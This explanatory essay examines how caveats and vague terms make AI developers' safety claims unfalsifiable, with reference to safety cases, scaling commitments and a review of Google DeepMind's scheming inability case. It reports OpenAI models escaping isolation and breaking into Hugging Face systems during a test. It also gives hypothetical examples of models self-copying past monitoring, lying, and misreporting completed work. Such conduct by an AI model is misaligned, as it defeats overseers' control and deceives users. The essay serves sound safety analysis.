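# When Assumptions and Caveats Make AI Safety Claims Unfalsifiable

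## Safety claims and the documents that make them

AI developers publish statements about how much harm their models could do, and governments, business customers and the developers' own boards act on these statements. A *safety claim* is a statement that a given AI system, in a given use, poses no more than a given level of risk. Developers almost always qualify such claims. Some qualifications specify what the claim depends on, but others gradually weaken the claim until no observation could contradict it.

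Two invented versions of one claim show the difference. In the first, a developer writes:

> Our model gives people without laboratory training no meaningful help towards making a biological weapon. We assume that our tests brought out the most the model can do. It scored 22 per cent on our laboratory troubleshooting test. If anyone gets it above 40 per cent, through better prompting or further training, this claim no longer holds.

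In the second, the same developer writes:

> Based on our current understanding, and under appropriate conditions of use, we do not expect our model to significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. No test captures everything a model can do, results may not carry over to every setting, and some risk will always remain.

Suppose a university group trains the model further and it scores 55 per cent. That result refutes the first version of the claim, because the developer said in advance that it would. The developer can still defend the second version by replying that further training was not an appropriate condition of use, that no test captures everything, and that the claim reflected its understanding at the time. A careful scientist could have written any one sentence of the second version, and the whole sounds more modest than the first, but no result would oblige the developer to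 admit it was wrong.

### Assumptions and caveats

An *assumption* is a statement that a safety claim relies on but the document does not establish. A *caveat* is any stated limit on a claim or its evidence, whether or not the claim depends on it.

A sentence can be both an assumption and a caveat. The first developer's remark about its tests limits the evidence, and the claim also depends on it. But many assumptions are never written down as caveats. The first version also assumes that a laboratory troubleshooting test measures the skills a weapon-maker would need, but readers have to infer that assumption.

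Whether a caveat conceals an assumption depends on the scope of the claim. Suppose a developer notes that it tested a model only in English. If its claim covers only English-language use, the claim doesn't depend on how the model behaves in other languages. If its claim covers all users, it assumes that the model is no more forthcoming in Korean, for example, than in English. A reader can usually detect such an assumption by supposing the worst about whatever the caveat leaves open (here, that the model is far more forthcoming in Korean) and asking whether the claim would still hold. Lists of limitations rarely make this distinction, so a long list may show that the writers were candid without showing what would make the claim false.

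### Four kinds of document

Developers make safety claims in several kinds of document, each tied to a different decision.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The people responsible for the system make the case, and a regulator or senior reviewer reads it before deciding whether the work may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars and aircraft, health services and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Their use for frontier models, the most capable AI models, dates mostly from 2024. That year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.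 The paper defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can begin.

A safety case usually states each assumption beside the step of the argument that needs it, and the assumptions vary with the kind of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, which assumes that the tests found everything the model can do. It can argue that its controls would stop a model that tried to cause one, which assumes that the controls hold against a model trying to get around them. It can argue that the model is trustworthy although capable of harm, which assumes that its good behaviour in tests continues outside them. For much more powerful systems, the developer can defer to the judgement of credible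 AI advisers, which assumes that the advisers deserve that trust.

An assumption can also go unstated when a document skips a step in its argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. To supply that argument, the writer would have had to explain why the tests covered attacks that nobody has seen yet.

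A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it, and it presents the evidence for releasing the model, which the developer has usually decided to do before anyone outside reads it. Customers, governments and researchers then use it to make their own decisions, such as whether to use the model in a hospital. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company, as The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

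Assumptions in a system card tend to be scattered through the descriptions of individual tests, and few developers collect them in one place. Some are in a different document. OpenAI's *Safety* page, for example, lists an addendum dated 26 October 2026 that extends the GPT-6 Astra system card to a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A developer that issues an addendum without repeating an earlier test assumes that the earlier result still holds for the new model.

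A *risk report* is a developer's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models and practices. It informs whether the developer can continue as it is or needs stronger safeguards. Because it is issued on a regular schedule rather than at a launch, as a system card is, it can cover models that the company uses only internally, which may never launch and so may never have a system card. The assumptions usually appear where the report moves from describing a danger to judging its size. Another common assumption is that neither the models nor how people use them will change much before the next report.

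In a *scaling commitment*, also called a frontier safety framework or a responsible scaling policy, a developer states which safeguards or pauses will follow when a model reaches a given capability. The commitment implies a safety claim, namely that the risk stays acceptable as long as the developer keeps its promise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

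The assumptions in a scaling commitment are in its thresholds and conditions. A promise to act when a model crosses a threshold is useful only if the developer notices in time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them provided for tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and for halting development if the safeguards fell short. It also found that developers might update the policies as they learned more. In August 2026, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests.

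Some of this material is now tied to legal obligations. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the older framework to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It covers OpenAI's released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

### Where things stand in late 2026

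Until recently, most safety cases for frontier AI were sketches by researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included the idea of safety cases in their scaling commitments. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues objected that this work came too late in a model's life. They said developers built and tested a model, then argued that it was safe to release because the tests had found nothing wrong. They contrasted this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with test flights as one step among many. A safety case written at the end risks becoming what assurance specialists call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

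OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases for training itself. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, state that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Ideally, that documentation would be a safety case. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

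The procedure around these documents is more concrete than the word "aspirational" suggests. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the guidelines call for a second staff member to write a dissenting report looking for holes in each safety case, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected training must start at once. That last rule works only if the safety case is precise enough for someone to recognise such a finding, so a case worded like the second invented claim above would never trigger the plan.

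OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gave a broader account and stated that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described a review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review examines the safeguards as well as the model, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). By OpenAI's account, safety cases had gone from an aspiration to a practice in seven weeks. The September text set a demanding standard, and an outsider cannot tell from the word "introduced" how much of it the company has met.

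A dissenting report also needs employees who are willing to dissent. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledged that several versions of events were circulating.

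Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on risk reports, which it publishes. Outside reviewers also publish their comments on these reports, as METR did for the August 2026 report. The comments give readers a second opinion from people who have seen more information than the public has.

### What "falsifiable" means

A claim is *falsifiable* if someone could describe, in advance, an observation that would show it to be false. A falsifiable claim need not be false, or even doubtful. "This bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry" is falsifiable, and it is true of most motorway bridges. "This bridge is suitable for appropriate traffic" is not falsifiable, because if a lorry brings the bridge down, whoever wrote the claim can say that the lorry was not appropriate traffic.

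In its November account, OpenAI stated that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This claim is falsifiable because a single run that continued for a minute after the order would contradict it. Assumptions can be falsifiable too, and one of OpenAI's has already failed. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now also monitors them in nearly all uses. OpenAI could learn from one incident that isolation was not enough, because a single connection refutes the assumption that a model cannot reach the internet.

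Unlike OpenAI in July, most people who rely on a safety claim cannot read the logs, rerun the tests or question the engineers. Even specialist assessors get limited access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

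A reader with no access can still compare a safety claim with what happens later, or ask someone with access to check it. Both depend on the claim being falsifiable. If it rules nothing out, later events cannot count against it, and an assessor with access has nothing definite to look for. The reader can then rely only on the reputation of the developer, who chose the claim's wording.

A falsifiable claim can still be false, and a developer can attach a falsifiable assumption that has no bearing on whether the model is safe to release. An assumption is useful to an outside reader if it is specific, checkable, and relevant to the release decision.

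## How qualifications empty a claim

Each condition a developer attaches to a safety claim leaves fewer ways for events to contradict it. A few conditions may make the claim more accurate. But with enough of them, or one badly chosen one, no outcome could contradict the claim, even though it still reads like a prediction.

### What a claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, wrote that a good scientific theory forbids certain events, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun would bend passing starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found them in their usual positions, the theory would have been wrong. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority.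 Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child (he needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime) and equally a man who risks his life to save one (he needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue). Adler's admirers were impressed that the theory fitted every case, but Popper came to see this as its weakness, because no behaviour could count against it.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone break into a power grid. Any break-in that relied on the model would contradict the claim. If the developer adds "provided that people use it only through our own service", a break-in with a stolen copy of the model no longer contradicts the claim. If it also adds "provided that our monitoring is running", neither does a break-in that happens while the monitoring is down.

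A claim that depends on assumptions A1 to An rules out harm only when all of them are true. To refute it, someone has to show that harm occurred and that every assumption held at the time. With three assumptions, harm contradicts the claim in only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false, and with ten assumptions, in only one of 1,024.

A qualification can be worth adding even though it leaves fewer ways to refute the claim. If the model is safe only with monitoring, including that condition makes the claim more accurate, and customers without monitoring learn not to rely on it. The claim becomes less useful when its conditions rarely hold, or when nobody can tell whether they do.

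An assumption instead strengthens a claim if the developer asserts that the assumption is true. "The model is safe, and nobody can get a copy of it" is a stronger claim than "the model is safe", because one stolen copy refutes it even if the thief does no damage. "The model is safe if nobody can get a copy of it" is a weaker claim, because a theft doesn't refute it even if the thief does damage. The common phrase "we assume that nobody can get a copy" could mean either, so a developer that used it can say after a theft that it meant the weaker claim. A careful writer therefore makes clear from the start whether the developer is asserting the assumption or only making the claim conditional on it.

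### Blaming an assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also rely on theories about their instruments and on many other hypotheses they take for granted. If the prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

One of his examples concerned F. E. Neumann's proposal that the vibrations of polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two beams meeting in a certain way should produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment and no bands appeared, which seemed to refute the proposal. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep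 Neumann's proposal by assuming instead that intensity depends on potential energy.

The American logician W. V. Quine went further. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* he argued that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, even if they have to plead that they were hallucinating. Philosophers now use the name *Duhem–Quine problem* for the fact that one can always blame a failed prediction on a background assumption, although the two men held different views. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem denied only that an experiment could conclusively refute a hypothesis in isolation, which does not imply that someone can always save a hypothesis by adjusting the rest.

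Even Duhem's more modest point can make safety claims hard to refute. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives untrained people no meaningful help with dangerous laboratory work. An outside group then gives ten untrained volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills, and six of them complete it with the model's help. The developer could accept that its claim was false, or it could reply that the volunteers knew more biology than the group realised, that the task was easier than the real thing, or that the group had used a version of the model without the usual filters. Any of these replies might be correct, and the result alone cannot show whether one is.

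People who assess AI models can often check assumptions one at a time. They can look up the volunteers' qualifications and check which version of the model the group used, without running the trial again. Duhem thought physicists couldn't examine each part separately, as a watchmaker can, and compared them to a doctor who has to infer an illness from its effects on the whole body.

### Death by a thousand qualifications

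A developer can make one such reply in good faith, but a series of them can leave nothing of the original claim. The philosopher Antony Flew illustrated this in *Theology & Falsification* (1950) with a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One insists that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer then decides that the gardener is also intangible, silent and scentless. His companion asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

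Flew was writing about religious belief, but his argument applies to other claims too. To assert something is to deny its opposite, so one way to find out what people mean by a statement is to ask what they would accept as evidence against it. If they would accept nothing, they have denied nothing and therefore asserted nothing. Flew called qualifying a claim until it asserts nothing "death by a thousand qualifications" and noted that someone can do this without noticing.

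The same thing could happen to a claim that a model does not deceive its users. Researchers catch the model lying in a test, and the developer says the claim was about ordinary use. A customer finds that the model reported finishing work it had never started, and the developer says the model was mistaken and did not intend to deceive. Someone then finds a plan to mislead the customer in the model's written reasoning, and the developer says written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model intends. Specialists could defend each reply, but together the replies rule out every kind of evidence that could have shown deception. The remaining claim is about an intention nobody can detect.

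Flew also stressed that people usually stop qualifying a claim before it becomes empty. The invisible man in H. G. Wells's novel cannot be seen, but he can be heard, touched and smelt, so a search for him could succeed or fail. The claim about deception would likewise have remained testable after its first qualification, since customers can observe ordinary use. To check whether a claim has been qualified too far, a reader can ask the question that Flew put to believers: "what is this apparent guarantee really a guarantee against?"

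### Five ways of emptying a claim

A developer can empty a claim by gradually retreating from it, but can also do so in a single sentence, before anything has gone wrong. The claims below are invented unless a company is named.

*Undefined terms* are the easiest to overlook. Popper called it a "typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. "Our model gives criminals no significant advantage" is equally hard to refute if the developer never defines "significant". Whether fraud attempts double or rise tenfold among people who use the model, the developer can call the increase insignificant. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same weakness unless the company also states what level of risk would be too high.

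A long list of conditions can empty a claim even if each one is precise. A developer might state that its coding agent will not damage a customer's systems, provided the customer runs it on an isolated machine, limits its access to passwords, reviews every change, keeps daily backups, installs each update within a week and never connects it to another agent. An auditor could check all six conditions. But if only one customer in fifty meets them all, the claim does not cover the other forty-nine, and most accidents will not contradict it. The developer could avoid this by reporting how many customers meet all six.

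A single condition can empty a claim if it is as strong as the claim itself. One example is "the model is safe to release, provided that there are no unknown failure modes". If the model causes harm in a way that the developer did not foresee, the condition was false, so the harm does not refute the claim. Only a failure that the developer already knew about could refute it, and a developer that believes it has fixed all of those has claimed little more than a tautology. "Our safeguards prevent misuse, provided that they work as intended" has the same defect. A reader can detect it by asking whether anyone could establish the condition without first establishing the claim.

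*Open-ended exceptions* are harder to judge. Philosophers have long argued over whether laws that hold only "other things being equal" have any testable content, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* describes as a major challenge. John Earman and John Roberts discuss it as a dilemma in which the law is false without its exceptions and may assert no definite relation with them. Yet some open-ended exceptions are clear enough. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives the example that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, except for commoners who had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed unusual gallantry as ordinary sailors, "or something like that". The listed exceptions indicate what else would qualify, so a man who bribed a clerk probably fits, while a shopkeeper's son who simply applied does not.

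If a developer writes "our model refuses to help with malware, except in rare edge cases" without giving examples of edge cases, it can call any successful request an edge case. The qualification "except when users disguise the request, for instance as fiction or as a translation exercise" is also open-ended, but a reader can tell that it doesn't cover a plain request for malware.

The last way is to *add conditions after a failure*. Popper thought this had happened to Marx's theory of history. Its early predictions were testable, and events proved some of them wrong, but Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches any attempt by a model to copy itself to another computer. A model then uses the company's backup software to copy itself undetected, and the developer says the claim covered only direct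 transfers. The narrower claim may be true and useful, but it is a new claim written to fit the incident, so the incident is no evidence for it. The old claim was false, and anyone who relied on it needs to know that.

After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI accepted that its assumption about isolation had failed. It could instead have emptied the claim by replying that its isolation worked except against routes nobody had thought of.

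### How much risk a conditional claim allows

Some safety claims state an upper limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of harm. If that limit depends on assumptions, the limit the developer has actually established can be much higher.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for risks such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics. They observed that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of a catastrophe *given that their argument is sound*. The same goes for a safety claim and its assumptions. Write A for "all the assumptions hold", and read the upright bar as "given that". The overall risk is then:

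P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

The developer's 1 per cent is the first term on the right, P(harm | A). Usually the developer has not estimated P(harm | not A), the risk if an assumption fails. All anyone knows is that it cannot exceed 1, which gives an upper limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(not A)

Suppose a claim rests on twenty independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to hold. The probability that all twenty hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the risk of harm is 1 per cent when they all hold, and harm is certain in the worst case when any fails, the upper limit on the overall risk is 0.01 × 0.36 + 0.64, or about 64.5 per cent. The true risk may be tiny, but a reader who knows only the developer's 1 per cent and its confidence in each assumption cannot rule out a risk as high as 64.5 per cent.

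To bring the limit down to 2 per cent, the developer would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure of each assumption. It could also lower the limit by making fewer assumptions. With two assumptions, each 95 per cent likely, the limit is about 10.7 per cent.

Assumptions are rarely independent, because several often depend on the same fact. A developer may assume that its capability tests were accurate, that its tests for deception were accurate and that the model behaved normally during a trial period. All three could fail together if the model can recognise a test. If all twenty assumptions hold or fail together, the probability that they hold is 95 per cent and the limit falls to about 6 per cent. If no two ever fail together, their 5 per cent chances of failure add up to 100 per cent, so one assumption is always false and the claim guarantees nothing. Real cases lie between these extremes,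 and being 95 per cent sure of each assumption is not enough to work out where.

Dependence between assumptions can be handled by estimating the probability of each one given that the earlier ones hold, and then multiplying. Ord and colleagues do this for scientific arguments, which they divide into a background theory, a model that applies it and the calculations. If the first of twenty assumptions is 95 per cent likely, and each later one is 99 per cent likely once all those before it hold, the whole set holds with a probability of about 78 per cent, and the limit is about 22 per cent. This arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that when assumptions fail together, several protections may disappear at once, which makes harm more likely in those cases.

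The limit also counts every failed assumption as a disaster, and most are not. If a developer assumed that customers would install updates within a week and one customer took ten days, probably nothing would happen. Suppose that when at least one of the twenty independent assumptions fails, harm follows only 2 per cent of the time. The overall risk is then about 1.6 per cent, close to the developer's published figure.

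| Twenty assumptions, with a 1 per cent risk if all hold | Chance that all hold | Highest overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 95 per cent likely | 36 per cent | 64.5 per cent |
| Independent, each 99.95 per cent likely | 99 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Each 95 per cent likely, all hold or fail together | 95 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Each 95 per cent likely, no two ever fail together | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
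| Independent, each 95 per cent likely, 2 per cent risk if any fails | 36 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

In the last row, almost all the reassurance comes from the 2 per cent figure. The developer needs evidence for that figure, which it cannot get from tests run while every assumption held. It would have to switch off a safeguard, or let the tester break a condition on purpose, and observe the result. The developer would start with the assumptions whose failure could do the most harm.

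The correction matters most when the published risk is very small. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Even if the chance of a flaw in the report is only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. They think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

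A physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. It quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much larger than the predicted risk.

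A developer can reduce the problem by adding a second argument that does not share the assumptions of the first. If each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), writing about software engineering in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, observe that assessors can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true, so they need a formal way to treat their confidence in it. For an AI developer, this means publishing both the risk if the assumptions hold and the probability that they hold. Developers now tend to publish at most one of these numbers.

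### Is falsifiability too strict a standard?

Many safety claims are about rare events, and strict falsifiability is a poor standard for them. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from its models at less than one in ten thousand. If a catastrophe happens next year, the estimate could still have been right. If ten years pass without one, that is weak evidence for the estimate, because even a yearly risk of one in a hundred would leave about a 90 per cent chance of the same result. Strictly speaking, no run of results contradicts a statement about probability, and testing this one by waiting would mean risking the catastrophe.

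The Duhem–Quine problem arises because every scientific claim has background assumptions. The claim that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry, for example, assumes that the steel matches its specification. If having assumptions made a claim empty, engineering and physics would be empty too.

Both objections are correct about strict falsifiability, but they don't make all qualified claims equivalent. The engineer can test a sample of the steel without loading the bridge, and chose the required grade of steel before construction. It is therefore more useful to ask whether people can test a claim's assumptions separately, and whether the developer fixed them beforehand, than to ask whether the claim is strictly falsifiable.

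Testing assumptions separately makes claims about rare harm easier to check, because nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. The developer's figure of one in ten thousand may rest partly on the assumption that its monitoring misses no more than one dangerous request in a hundred. Testers can stage 300 such requests in an afternoon, and if the assumption is right, they should expect about three misses at most. Twelve or more would occur by chance in fewer than one such trial in ten thousand, so if the testers count twelve, the developer should give up both the assumption and the published figure that depends on it. This refutation is statistical, and it depends on the testers agreeing in advance how many misses would be too many.

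Reviewers can sometimes reject an assumption without running a test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that borrows part of its argument from Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The argument contained several substitutions. One treated the stealth of humans in threat scenarios as equivalent to the stealth of an AI system in use. Another treated a model without stealth or awareness of its situation as unable to do unacceptable harm, although a model might do harm openly. The paper concludes that none of four such simplifications qualified as false but harmless. The reviewers could find these weaknesses because the safety case stated the substitutions explicitly.

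Fixing the assumptions beforehand prevents the developer from choosing them to suit the result. Popper wanted scientists to agree before a test which observations would refute the theory, and doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done so. But sometimes nobody notices that a test is faulty until the results come in. Duhem, writing about physiology, described a rule that allows for this. An experimenter may attribute an unexpected movement to a secondary cause only if a special experiment has given evidence of that cause.

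The developer whose model helped six of ten volunteers could follow the same rule. If it set a limit before the trial on how much biology the volunteers could know, and records show that four of the six had worked in a laboratory, it has good reason to reject the result and ask for a new trial. If it never defined "untrained" and its only evidence about the volunteers is that they succeeded, the result should count against its claim.

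## Stating the claim so that something could contradict it

The assumptions that a safety claim needs depend on what it covers, so the first step is to settle what the developer is claiming.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of an "unambiguously defined property" and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For example, a carmaker might claim that a new car stops from 100 kilometres an hour within 40 metres, on a dry road, in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts, for its first 30,000 kilometres. Anyone with a test track could test this claim.

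### The five parts of a safety claim

A complete safety claim about an AI model specifies the harm, the system, the setting and its users, the period, and the decision that the claim supports. If a developer leaves one of these parts undefined, it can define that part after an incident so that the claim doesn't cover the incident.

Suppose a developer states that its model "could not cause severe harm in internal deployment". Eight months later, engineers at a subsidiary use the model to update some payment software. The update is faulty, card payments fail across a country for a day, and businesses lose $600 million. The developer has a reply for each part it left undefined:

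| Undefined part | Reply open to the developer |
|---|---|
| Harm | A loss of $600 million is serious but not severe |
| System | The claim was about the model, and the tool that installed the update did the damage |
| Setting and users | Engineers at a subsidiary are not internal users |
| Period | The claim described the model at launch, and two updates have changed it since |
| Decision | The claim came from a research paper, and nobody should have relied on it when giving the model access to payment software |

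Any one of these replies is enough to protect the claim from contrary evidence, so a developer that defines four parts carefully but leaves the fifth vague can still deny that the claim was contradicted.

To define the harm, the developer has to give its kind, amount and probability. The developer should also specify how the harm would come about, because tests of whether a model would help a terrorist provide little evidence about whether it would act against its developer on its own.

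The system usually includes more than the model. Developers connect the model to tools that run code or search the web, give it a memory of earlier work, and add filters and monitoring. A new tool may let the model do things it could not do when the developer tested it.

Developers often describe the setting in words that sound clearer than they are. PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter backed by British lawmakers, accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment by publishing its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The letter asked the company to define "deployment" so that any model open to the public counts as deployed. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a spokesperson answered that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. If a commitment depends on when a model is deployed, and nobody has defined "deployed",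 both sides can believe they are right.

A claim needs to state the period it covers because developers update models and users find ways to get more out of an unchanged model. It also needs to name the decision it is meant to inform, because that decision determines how strong the evidence has to be. A dozen tests may be plenty for a paper proposing a new way to test models but far too few for connecting a model to a payment system.

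### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to fill in all five parts, even for a developer that sets out its argument in detail. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in it that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.

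This is an *inability argument*, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. The developer does not have to show that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder.

Google DeepMind's argument has two branches. In the first, the company claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*. Stealth is the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. The company based this claim on published research and its own analysis of possible threats. In the second branch, it claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, all using proxy tasks.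 If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Apart from this, the reviewers relied only on what the company had published.

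The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Even so, they found the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and commended the company for publishing the tests for others to use. They also thought that the case was more open about its structure and possible weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model, and that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

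### What the main claim left open

The main claim in the safety case's central diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. The diagram uses X and Y as placeholders for the model and its deployment, and never names a particular model or setting.

This claim is also broader than the argument for it. The text of the paper is mostly about severe harm *through scheming*, but the diagram covers severe harm of any kind. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The tests did not examine whether the model could help a criminal cause severe harm, but a reader could still take the diagram to rule that out. If the model did give such help, the company could point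 to the narrower wording in the text.

The safety case does not define "severe harm". In a separate paper from April 2025, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It excluded harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, and included the permanent destruction of humanity. It said society should decide what counts between those extremes. A company can state how much harm its safety case covers without deciding how much harm society should accept, a decision few people would want it to make alone. Barrett and colleagues needed a threshold to review the case, so they set their own, counting as severe any single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based it on a New York law and a British government scale for assessing risks.

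The company has since added another undefined degree of harm. The April 2026 edition of its scaling commitment, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, has separate capability levels for "significant" and "severe" risks. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in which of these words they use, and that the framework does not explain how the levels differ in practice.

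The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in the claim was the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards, so they described a typical system with eleven components, including the people who assign its tasks and those who can shut it down. They said Google DeepMind's tests examined mainly one component, the language model, which limits what the results can support. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show the two abilities on the chosen tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in use, partly because nine of the eleven tests for situational awareness were variations on one task.

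The safety case was for "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It does not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who would check its work. The same mistake could do far more damage under the wider meaning, because Google runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud computing business. The distinction matters more now because Google DeepMind's 2026 framework requires some safeguards only for public releases and "high-risk internal deployment". Someone therefore has to decide which internal uses are high-risk.

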